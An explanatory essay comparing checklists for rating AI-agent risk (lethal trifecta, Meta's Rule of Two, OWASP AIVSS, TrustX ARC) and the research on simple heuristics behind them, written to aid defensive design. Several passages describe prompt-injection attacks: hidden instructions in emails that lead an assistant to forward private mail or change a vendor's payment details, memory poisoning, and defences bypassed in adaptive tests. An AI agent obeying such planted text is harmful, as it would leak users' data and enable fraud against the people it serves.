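# When simple checklists for AI agent risk work and when they mislead

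## What is an agent-risk checklist, and what decision does it serve?

An agent-risk checklist is a short list of questions about an AI agent and a rule for turning the answers into a judgement of how dangerous it is. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as an email account or a database, to pursue a goal over several steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and adds that agents have a degree of autonomy. Companies that deploy agents use checklists to decide which ones can run freely and which need limits.

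Suppose a company wants to give its staff an inbox assistant. Like Email-Bot, a hypothetical agent in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it would summarise new mail from any sender, search old mail for context and send replies. The company must decide whether the assistant may send replies without a person approving each one. Its reviewer has no record of past incidents and no time for a full security test, only a page of yes/no questions. Private users face the same choice, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warns them against letting the assistant send mail without their approval.

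The main danger here is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a stranger could send an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to collect private messages and forward them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He thinks developers may never remove the weakness completely, and advises them to limit what a hijacked system could do.

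Attackers already hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which one message contained both a conventional lure for the human reader and concealed instructions for the assistant. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the reviewer cannot tell from this report how often to expect such attacks.

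### Properties, criterion and verdict

A property is a feature of an agent that a checklist records, such as access to private data. Psychologists call it a cue. The criterion is the outcome the checklist should predict, for instance a harmful incident within a year. The verdict is the output of the rule, such as "high risk", "tier 2" or "needs supervision".

Most properties on an agent-risk checklist are indicators of harm, and it is easy to mistake them for the harm itself. Access to private data, for example, harms nobody on its own. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) illustrates the distinction with wristwatches. Accuracy is part of what makes a watch good, while the name Rolex on the dial is an indicator, useful only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy, durability and other merits. Scriven rates that correlation as low. A company therefore has to find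 out how well the properties on its checklist correlate with the incidents it wants to avoid.

Yes/no questions also lose information about amounts. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a three-question scheme for heart-attack patients in which one question is whether the patient is older than 62.5. The answer is yes for both a 63-year-old and a 90-year-old. Similarly, the answer to "Can it reach private data?" is yes for both an agent with access to one employee's mailbox and an agent with access to the whole customer database.

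### Four forms of rule

Suppose the company's page has five questions. Three follow Meta's list, and the other two are yes/no versions of ratings from the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

1. Does the agent read text that outsiders wrote?
2. Can it reach private data or sensitive systems?
3. Can it send messages or change records without a person's approval?
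4. Does it keep a memory from one session to the next?
5. Can it do something that nobody can undo?

A tally adds up the properties present, each with equal weight, and compares the sum with a cut-off. If x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the tally flags an agent when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ k,

where n is the number of properties and k is the cut-off. An example for agents would be "flag any agent with three or more yes answers out of five". AIVSS, a scoring system for agent vulnerabilities from the software-security group OWASP, contains a tally of ten properties. Outside computing, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, illustrate the form with Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a list of 13 true/false statements that predicts a win for the governing party in a US presidential election if eight or more favour it.

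An all-of rule flags an agent only when every listed property is present, for example "flag an agent that reads outsiders' text, can access private data and can send messages without approval". Meta's Rule of Two has this form. An any-of rule flags an agent when at least one listed property is present or rated high, for example "flag an agent if any answer on the page is yes". Both are special cases of the tally over the same list of properties, with k = 1 for the any-of rule and k = n for the all-of rule.

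Ordered questions work differently because the reviewer may stop before the last one. Psychologists call the simplest version a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes/no questions, each of which can end in a decision. As Wang and colleagues define it, a tree with m questions has m + 1 exits, one at each question before the last and two at the last. For agents, the first question might be whether the agent can send messages or change records without approval. If it can't, the reviewer passes it. If it can, the reviewer asks whether it reads text written by outsiders, and flags it if it does. If it doesn't, the last question is whether it can do something that nobody can undo. The reviewer flags it if it can and passes it if it can't.

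Some software applies ordered questions to single actions instead of whole agents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that checks each proposed action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and sends any action on neither list to a human.

Applied to four invented agents, the example rules give these verdicts:

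| Agent | Questions answered yes | Tally (three or more) | All-of (questions 1 to 3) | Any-of (any yes) | Ordered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant that sends replies itself | 1, 2, 3, 5 | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Inbox assistant that only drafts replies and keeps a memory | 1, 2, 4 | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| Coding agent on internal systems that reads only vetted material | 2, 3, 5 | flag | pass | flag | flag |
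| Room-booking agent that reads only colleagues' requests | 3 | pass | pass | flag | pass |

The rules give the same result only for the assistant that sends its own replies. The reviewer's answers are the same under every rule, so the differences come entirely from how each rule combines them.

The tally can also count one feature twice. In this example, an agent that sends email without approval gets a yes on question 3 and usually another on question 5, because a sent email can't be recalled. Scriven warns that items on a scoring list must not overlap for this reason. Double counting doesn't affect the all-of and any-of rules, because asking the same thing twice doesn't change whether every answer is yes or whether at least one is.

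### Scoring checklists and procedural checklists

Many people associate checklists with pilots and surgeons, whose lists mostly remind them of steps. These procedural checklists serve a different purpose from an agent-risk checklist. The scoping review *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* traces their spread to a 1935 aircraft accident, in which a crew took off without releasing the lock that held the plane's control surfaces still. Two expert pilots died, and Boeing then wrote checklists so that crews would complete such tasks. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist is also procedural. The operating team goes through its 19 items before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room.

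A scoring checklist produces a verdict on the thing being reviewed. Scriven's examples include the lists that judges use to rate skaters or farm produce, and he sets stricter conditions for these than for memory aids. Something bad can get a high score if the list omits an important item, whereas a memory aid with a missing item still helps with the items it has.

The preflight list has features of both, as Scriven observes. The crew follows it in order, but almost every item is also necessary for safe flight, so one failed item is enough to ground the plane. That makes it an any-of rule for refusing take-off.

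This difference affects which evidence applies to an agent-risk checklist. *Prevention of Surgical Site Infections in Neonates and Children* links the surgical checklist to fewer complications and deaths, and attributes the gain to greater attention and accuracy among staff. It also describes a Toronto children's hospital where a checklist raised the correct use of preventive antibiotics from 52% to 67%. Those results concern people carrying out steps they already knew to be right. They do not support the idea that counting an agent's properties separates dangerous agents from harmless ones. An agent programme may well need a procedural list too ("revoke the test credentials before launch"), but that list's success would not be evidence that the scoring list works.

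### What the verdict is for

A company can use a checklist's verdict to make at least four kinds of decision. It can approve or refuse the agent. It can assign the agent to a tier with its own controls, which is the purpose of ARC. For example, ARC grades autonomy from human involvement in every action to operation with no real-time oversight. The company can also require supervision, as Meta does when an agent needs all three properties on Meta's list within one session. Or it can send the agent to specialists for a deeper review.

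A rule that works for one of these decisions may fail for another. The any-of rule in the table flags every agent, including the room-booking agent. Using it to refuse agents would shut down the whole programme, but it might be tolerable for picking agents for a ten-minute conversation with the security team. The all-of rule has only two outcomes, flag and pass, so it cannot sort agents into three tiers without some addition.

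Supervision has a drawback that is easy to overlook because supervising an agent looks cautious. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. A rule that requires human approval for nearly every agent can therefore make that approval a less effective check.

The choice of criterion matters just as much. The coding agent in the table passes the all-of rule because it reads no outside text, and that verdict is reasonable if the criterion is harm from prompt injection. The same agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta itself says that satisfying its rule is not enough to protect against agents' own errors or excessive privileges. A company that treats a pass as approval for all purposes is using the rule to judge risks it does not cover.

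Sensitivity is the share of dangerous agents that a rule flags, and specificity is the share of harmless agents that it passes. How likely a flagged agent is to be dangerous also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all agents that are dangerous.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 agents, of which 20 would cause a harmful incident within a year, a base rate of 2%. Its rule has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The rule flags 18 of the 20 dangerous agents and 196 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 214 flagged agents, about 8%, are dangerous. The rule is useful for choosing which agents deserve a deeper review, since specialists look at about a fifth of the agents and find nearly all the dangerous ones. It is a poor basis for refusing agents, because the company would turn away 196 harmless agents to stop 18 dangerous ones. If the base rate were 20%,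 the same rule would flag 340 agents, of which 180, slightly more than half, would be dangerous.

*The power of simplicity* describes a real medical case in which the verdict suited the decision badly. Doctors at a Michigan hospital, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed it. Even if those 90 in every 100 included all 25 who needed the unit, they also included 65 of the 75 who did not, so specificity was 13% at best. This excessive caution overcrowded the unit and reduced the quality of care, harming the patients it was supposed to protect.

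The hospital first tried a chart of some 50 probabilities with a pocket calculator. This allocated patients better than the doctors had, but the doctors disliked it because they did not understand it. Two University of Michigan researchers then replaced it with a fast-and-frugal tree of three questions. Patients with a particular anomaly in their electrocardiogram went straight to coronary care. Patients without it went to a regular bed if chest pain was not their chief complaint. For the rest, the doctor checked a short list of other factors. Wang and colleagues report a proof that moving the alarm exits earlier in such a tree produces fewer misses and more false alarms, other things being equal.

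### Where the study of simple rules comes from

Trees and tallies are both fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple decision rules that need little information or computation. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics more generally as efficient processes that ignore part of the information.

The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon objected in the 1950s to the perfectly rational person of economic theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and calculates the best choice. One of his counterexamples was chess, where an exhaustive calculation would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon wanted a theory of "bounded rationality", suited to the information and computing power people actually have. One of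 his proposals was satisficing, which means taking the first option that reaches a set threshold for good enough. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the decision-maker's abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other.

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) drew on satisficing to propose a family of exact, step-by-step rules that base each decision on a single reason. Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and colleagues built a research programme around ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment it is used in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a meadow where many insects are on the plants and few are flying. A bird that picks insects off leaves will eat well there and a bird that catches them in flight will not, although neither method is better in general.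 A rule's accuracy likewise depends on both the rule and its environment, and researchers measure it by testing the rule against rival methods on cases that were not used to develop it.

*Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer) divides the programme into a descriptive half, on the rules people actually use, and a normative half, on the environments in which a given rule succeeds or fails. The normative half matters more to a company, which chooses its checklist deliberately and need not care whether human minds work the same way. But the evidence comes from other settings, with tasks such as guessing the populations of German cities, where nobody is trying to mislead the guesser. Some of the people who write to an inbox assistant will try to mislead it.

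The rival heuristics-and-biases programme, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, treats departures from logic and probability theory as errors caused by mental shortcuts. In its best-known test of base rates, 15% of a city's cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at 80%, but the intended answer is 41%. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, replies that the norms of logic and probability theory apply only where all possible outcomes and their consequences are known, and that elsewhere a rule should be judged by how well it predicts. A reviewer could still easily make the same mistake with the 1,000 agents above. After hearing that the rule catches 90% of dangerous agents, the reviewer might conclude that a flagged agent is 90% likely to be dangerous,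 when the figure is 8%.

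## How do the checklists now in use turn properties into a verdict?

Published checklists for agents use the same few forms of rule as the company's one-page list, although some look more elaborate. Writing each one as a formula and applying it to the same agent, such as Meta's inbox assistant, Email-Bot, makes the similarity clear.

### The lethal trifecta

The shortest scheme comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three properties:

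- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out

If p, u and e stand for these properties, and each is 1 when the agent has it and 0 when it doesn't, the rule flags an agent when

p × u × e = 1.

If any property scores 0, the product is 0, so an agent with only two of the three properties passes. Each property gives an attacker one of the things a theft requires, which are a way to give the agent instructions, something to steal and a way to get it out. Vendors' repairs fit this account, since Willison reports that they promptly fixed almost all the known cases, usually by blocking the way out.

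External communication covers much more than sending email. Any tool that can make a web request can pass data to an attacker, even if the request only loads an image. A link that the agent shows the user can do the same if the user clicks it. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent can send messages could therefore miss that it can communicate externally.

The reviewer also has to count properties across all of an agent's tools, because users often combine tools from different suppliers. Sometimes a single tool has all three properties. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could reach private code, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can file. Email-Bot also has all three, so the trifecta flags it.

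As evidence, Willison lists 17 products in which he or others had reported this kind of exploit, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The list shows that the attack works against products from many companies. It doesn't show how many agents with all three properties went unharmed, or how many with only two came to harm, so nobody can calculate the rule's sensitivity or specificity from it. The rule also covers only data theft, and an attacker who wants to delete files doesn't need a way to send data out.

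### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta built on the trifecta, and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser, in October 2025. Under its Rule of Two, an agent that runs without supervision may have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

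To change state is to alter something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a record or booking a flight. Properties B and C each contain an "or", so the rule has two any-of questions inside an all-of rule. It flags an agent when

untrustworthy input AND (private data OR sensitive systems) AND (external communication OR change of state).

This gives four dangerous combinations, one of which is the trifecta, so the Rule of Two flags every agent that the trifecta flags, and some others. For example, only the Rule of Two flags a support agent that reads customers' tickets and can delete records in a production database but cannot send anything outside the company. Willison welcomes the wider rule for this reason in his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025, published as simonw), where he describes data theft as only one of the risks of prompt injection, and not the worst.

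The limit applies to a session because planted instructions remain in the model's context window, the text it is working from, until the agent starts afresh. Meta also lets an agent change its combination of properties partway through. An agent could browse the internet with properties A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. It would have had all three properties during the session, but it could never have sent out what it found in the internal systems. Meta wants to stop an attack from completing the path from A through B to C, so it considers this agent acceptable, but a reviewer who ticked boxes for the session as a whole would flag it.

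Long-term memory complicates the session limit. In one of OWASP's example attacks for its own scheme, an attacker conditions an assistant over several sessions through its stored memory. If an agent saves planted text and reads it again the next day, starting a new session doesn't remove the attacker's influence. The company would have to treat the memory as untrusted input.

The supervision that Meta requires for an agent with all three properties can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Email-Bot as described may therefore run only with supervision, and Meta suggests three ways to redesign it:

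- It reads mail only from trusted senders, which removes A.
- It works in a test environment without sensitive data, which removes B.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes C.

The last of these overlaps with the supervision exception. One reviewer could record an Email-Bot whose messages all need approval as having two properties, and another could record it as having three properties under supervision. The safeguard is the same, but a company that counts its three-property agents would get different totals from the two reviewers.

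Under either rule, adding software that tries to detect malicious text doesn't improve an agent's verdict. Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying. His newsletter describes a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

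Meta supports the rule with reasoning about how an attack proceeds and with four hypothetical agents. This reasoning is sound if an attacker needs all three properties to cause serious harm, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would classify real agents correctly.

### AIVSS

Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The reviewer starts with a specific vulnerability in an agent and rates it from 0 to 10 using CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The reviewer then scores ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial or limited) or 1 (full). The last column below gives illustrative scores for Email-Bot.

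| Property | Condition for a full score of 1 | Email-Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems or databases | 1 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Bases its own decisions on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
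| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it took an action | 0 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |
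| Sum | | 5.0 |

OWASP calls the effect of these properties an uplift, because they raise the score of the underlying flaw:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets it so close to 1 because an attack on an agent is often ordinary text, which takes little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The final score, rounded to one decimal place, is Critical at 9.0 or more, High from 7.0 to 8.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9 and Low below that.

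Suppose Email-Bot's tendency to obey instructions in incoming mail has a CVSS score of 5.0, an invented figure. The uplift is 5.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.425. With no mitigation, adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.425, which rounds to 7.4, or High.

This verdict depends on some debatable ratings. A mailbox is a narrower tool than control of a cloud system, so a reviewer might reasonably score tools at 0.5. The sum would then be 4.5 and the score 7.2, which is still High. Lowering one more property by half a point would bring the score down to 6.9, which is Medium.

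#### How much the tally matters

The ten properties have equal weight, but together they can add fewer points when the CVSS score is higher. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 is only 0.6 points below the maximum of 10, so the tally can add at most 0.6, even if the agent has all ten properties in full. A flaw at 2.1 is 7.9 points below the maximum, and at the default threat multiplier the tally can add almost 7.7, enough to move the flaw from Low to Critical. A single property with a full score adds about 0.06 points to the first flaw and about 0.77 to the second.

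OWASP reasons that an agent can multiply the damage from a technical flaw. Its example is SQL injection, which lets an attacker run commands on a database. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.0 and is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. The formula gives a matching result for an agent with a sum of 5.0 or more, since the score then reaches at least 9.0.

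The formula gives oddly high scores to mild flaws. OWASP's lowest-rated example is an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goal over many conversations. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, the agent's properties add up to 6.5, and the result is 7.1. Even if the CVSS score were 0, the agent would still get 6.3, because the properties' total would apply to the whole scale. OWASP accepts this and advises companies to limit such an agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since a patch alone would barely lower the score. That may be good advice, but a score of 6.3 for a flaw with no technical severity is a judgement about the agent, and a reader could easily mistake it for a judgement about the flaw.

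OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of risk. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three High. The order of findings hardly changes in these examples, though OWASP warns that the uplift can "significantly reshuffle" it. The only changes are that flaws with CVSS scores of 7.4 and 7.1 swap places, and two that tied at 9.4 get different scores. All ten agents have sums between 6.5 and 9.5, so the tally mainly pushes every score upwards. It would change the order more in a company with both very limited and very powerful agents.

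The mitigation factor can affect the score more than the tally does. It multiplies the whole score, so no flaw with strong mitigation can exceed 6.7, and none with partial mitigation can exceed 8.3. OWASP's example of tool misuse scores 9.9 without mitigation and would score 6.6 with strong mitigation, so one claim about safeguards would lower its rating from Critical to Medium. The 6.6 would also be well below the example's CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor".

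#### What the numbers can support

OWASP's scores are ordinal, so they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. A step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. The tally inside the formula has the same problem, because it counts the step from no memory to session memory as adding the same risk as the step from session memory to long-term memory, or as a comparable step in autonomy.

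OWASP also lists the properties that matter most for each category of risk. For the risk that nobody can trace an agent's actions, these are opacity, identity and non-determinism. The formula does not use this list and gives all ten properties the same weight in every case.

Each vulnerability gets its own score, so an agent with six known vulnerabilities has six scores. OWASP provides no formula for combining these into a classification of the whole agent. Instead, it recommends that a committee rate the agent High, Moderate or Low, using the scores and its own judgement. The AIVSS team is also developing a method based on decision trees that would turn the severity bands into decisions about what to fix.

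OWASP's evidence is a December 2025 survey of its contributors, who ranked access-control failures as the most severe of the ten categories, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. OWASP calls the survey "an external validation signal", although the people who answered it had contributed to the project. The survey records which risks these experts worry about, but it doesn't test whether agents with higher sums cause more harm. The mitigation factor of 0.67 likewise comes from agreement among the designers, and OWASP describes it as provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

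### TrustX ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, from July 2026, classifies whole agents. A reviewer gives an agent twelve ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- autonomy, the scope of its decisions and its authority to act
- how far its actions feed into one another over time
- how many systems it can reach and how many people a failure would affect
- its memory, and whether anyone can reverse what it does
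- its control over other agents
- the sensitivity of its data, the harm that could come from combining data, and the routes by which data could leave

The reviewer also chooses one of five levels of autonomy, which ARC takes from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level describes the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user only approves certain actions, and at level 5 the user only observes.

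ARC classifies an agent as low risk if all twelve ratings are 1 and their average is below 1.5. An agent is medium risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any rating is 3 or it operates at level 5. In borderline cases, operating at level 3 or 4 raises an agent from low to medium risk.

The average never changes the result. If all twelve ratings are 1, the average is exactly 1, so the requirement that it be below 1.5 adds nothing. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one rating must be 2 or 3, and that rating has already made the agent medium or high risk. The tier is therefore just the maximum:

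tier = max(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₂, a)

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the ratings. Autonomy levels 1 and 2 give a = 1, levels 3 and 4 give a = 2, and level 5 gives a = 3. The formula assumes that every otherwise low-risk agent at level 3 or 4 counts as borderline, a term ARC does not define. ARC consists of two any-of rules. Any 3 makes the agent high risk, and if there is no 3, any 2 makes it medium risk.

ARC is designed to let the maximum rating dominate. It calls this a "critical dimension" approach and argues that no number of low ratings should offset a high one. In its example, a decision-support system that only gives advice averages 1.42 but is high risk because some systems of this type handle regulated medical or financial data. ARC also says that the average helps to separate medium from low risk, but the average can't do that under ARC's rules. A knowledge assistant in its examples averages 1.17,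 far below 1.5, and is still medium risk because it has a session memory and can read internal documents.

The low tier is hard to reach. To qualify, an agent must have no memory, handle no confidential data and take no action beyond reading or advising, among other conditions. Four of ARC's seven example agents are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that suggests code while a programmer types is rated medium, although according to another part of ARC, such tools should be in the lowest tier.

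Taking the maximum also makes the verdict sensitive to a single rating. ARC's example transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, is medium risk because none of its ratings is above 2. It is rated 1 for authority to act, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Agents with "full transaction execution authority" get a 3. If a reviewer applied that description instead, the change would be enough to make the agent high risk. In AIVSS, by contrast, a disagreement about one property moves the score by a fraction of a point and changes the verdict only if the score is near a boundary. ARC lists subjective scoring among its main limitations.

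The autonomy level can have the same effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from what an agent can do. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day. If a company classed the calculator agent as level 5, it would count as high risk under ARC, however little harm it could do.

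Under ARC, low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as a kill switch, and high-risk agents need measures such as outside validation, continuous monitoring, and possibly board approval. A group of agents that work together gets the highest risk tier among its members.

Email-Bot is high risk under ARC. It sends mail with no real-time oversight, nobody can recall a sent email, and it can send data outside the company. Any one of these facts would justify a 3 and make Email-Bot high risk.

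### Singapore's capability framework

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a framework called Agentic Risk & Capability, also abbreviated ARC. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) start with 13 capabilities an agent may have, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements. They also examine the agent's components, such as its model and memory, and the design of the whole system, including who has access to what.

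They use capabilities rather than tools as the unit of analysis because the two don't match one to one. Several search services give an agent the same ability to look things up, while a single GitHub connector lets it both read and change code. A checklist of named tools would also go out of date quickly.

The framework maps each capability to specific risks, and each risk to recommended controls. Internet access, for instance, brings the risk of prompt injection through malicious websites. The controls come in three levels: those every organisation must adopt as written, those it should adopt or adapt, and those recommended for high-risk systems.

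Khoo and colleagues also say that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which is the assumption behind a tally. They add that this applies particularly where the capabilities have a significant impact. A count alone would give more scrutiny to an agent that can search the web, read images and hold a conversation than to one that can only make payments. The reference table partly avoids this problem, because a company looks up the risks of payments whatever else the agent can do.

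### What happens when the company redesigns Email-Bot

For every scheme that gives Email-Bot a verdict, the verdict on the original version is unfavorable, but the verdicts differ once the company tries to make it safer. The table compares the original with two of Meta's redesigns. The AIVSS column keeps the CVSS score at 5.0 and assumes no credit for mitigation, to isolate the effect of the tally.

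| Version of Email-Bot | Rule of Two | AIVSS | TrustX ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail and sends replies freely | Needs supervision | 7.4, High | High risk |
| Reads only trusted senders' mail and sends replies freely | May run unsupervised | 7.4, High | High risk |
| Reads all mail and sends a reply only after a person approves it | Passes with this approval | 6.9, Medium | High risk |

Limiting the bot to trusted senders blocks the attack that Meta is worried about, provided that no attacker controls a trusted sender's account. The restriction doesn't change the AIVSS tally or ARC's ratings, because neither list has an item for whether outsiders can write what the agent reads. AIVSS can still account for it through a lower CVSS score or as a mitigation. If the company counted it as partial mitigation, for example, the AIVSS score would fall from 7.4 to 6.2. ARC has no way to account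 for it. Its additional list for coding assistants includes prompt injection, but that list doesn't affect the tier.

In AIVSS, human approval lowers the autonomy score from 1 to 0 and the total by half a point, which happens to move the total from High to Medium. In ARC, it lowers the autonomy rating from 3 to 1, but the bot stays in the high tier because a sent email still can't be recalled. To leave that tier, the bot would have to do less, such as only drafting emails for the user to send.

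ARC's verdict isn't necessarily wrong, since a bot that reads only trusted mail can still send the wrong attachment to a client.

The evidence for the schemes is mostly known attacks, worked examples and expert opinion. None of it compares a scheme's verdicts with what the agents later did.

| Scheme | Form of rule | Inputs | Output | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's lethal trifecta | All-of | Three yes/no properties | Avoid the combination | Reported exploits in 17 products |
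| Meta's Rule of Two | All-of, with any-of questions inside two of the properties | Three yes/no properties within a session | May run unsupervised, or needs supervision | Reasoning about attack paths and four hypothetical agents |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Tally added to a severity score, then multiplied by a mitigation factor | CVSS score, ten properties scored 0, 0.5 or 1, threat level and mitigation | Score from 0 to 10 and a severity band for each vulnerability | Ten worked examples and a survey of contributors |
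| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Maximum, equivalent to two any-of rules | Twelve ratings from 1 to 3 and an autonomy level | Low, medium or high risk, with matching controls | Existing governance frameworks and seven illustrative profiles |
| GovTech's framework, by Khoo and colleagues | Reference table from capabilities to risks to controls | Components, design and capabilities | Relevant risks and recommended controls | A draft list of risks, each with a real example or academic study |
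| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Five-step scale for one property | The user's role | Autonomy level, with no risk verdict | Example systems and a worked scenario |

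## Why can a simple tally predict as well as a fitted model?

AIVSS gives its ten properties equal weight, although OWASP has no data showing that they matter equally. The alternative is to collect past cases and calculate each property's weight from them. In the 1970s, psychologists compared these two approaches and found that equal weights often predict about as well as calculated ones, and sometimes better. Their evidence comes from students and patients, and later work added cities, houses and court cases, but none of it concerns AI agents.

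The usual way to calculate weights is linear regression. A researcher takes cases with known outcomes and finds the weights w₁ to wₙ that bring the sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

as close as possible to those outcomes. A tally is the same sum with every weight equal to 1.

### Dawes's graduate students

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is the classic demonstration. Dawes studied 111 graduate students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 their teachers rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes predicted these ratings from three facts known at admission: the student's score on a standard test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college.

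He measured accuracy with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and outcomes lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. To test regression fairly, he used cross-validation, calculating the weights from half of the students and using them to predict the ratings of the other half. The correlation was .38. He then put the three predictors on a common scale, so that test scores in the hundreds wouldn't outweigh grades of 3 or 4, and added them with equal weights. This gave a correlation of .48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19.

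The committee's correlation of .19 is weak evidence. It covers only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, so the committee may have predicted as well as the tally did.

Dawes also reports other studies that allow the same comparison:

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
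|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students | 10 | .33 and .37 (two groups of judges) | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 3 | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Regression did better only for the patients, where there were about 78 cases per predictor, compared with nine at Illinois. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights. The Oregon result is close to this boundary, since half of the sample gives about 18 students per predictor. The number needed depends on how predictable the outcome is and how strongly the predictors correlate with one another.

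### The contest on 20 datasets

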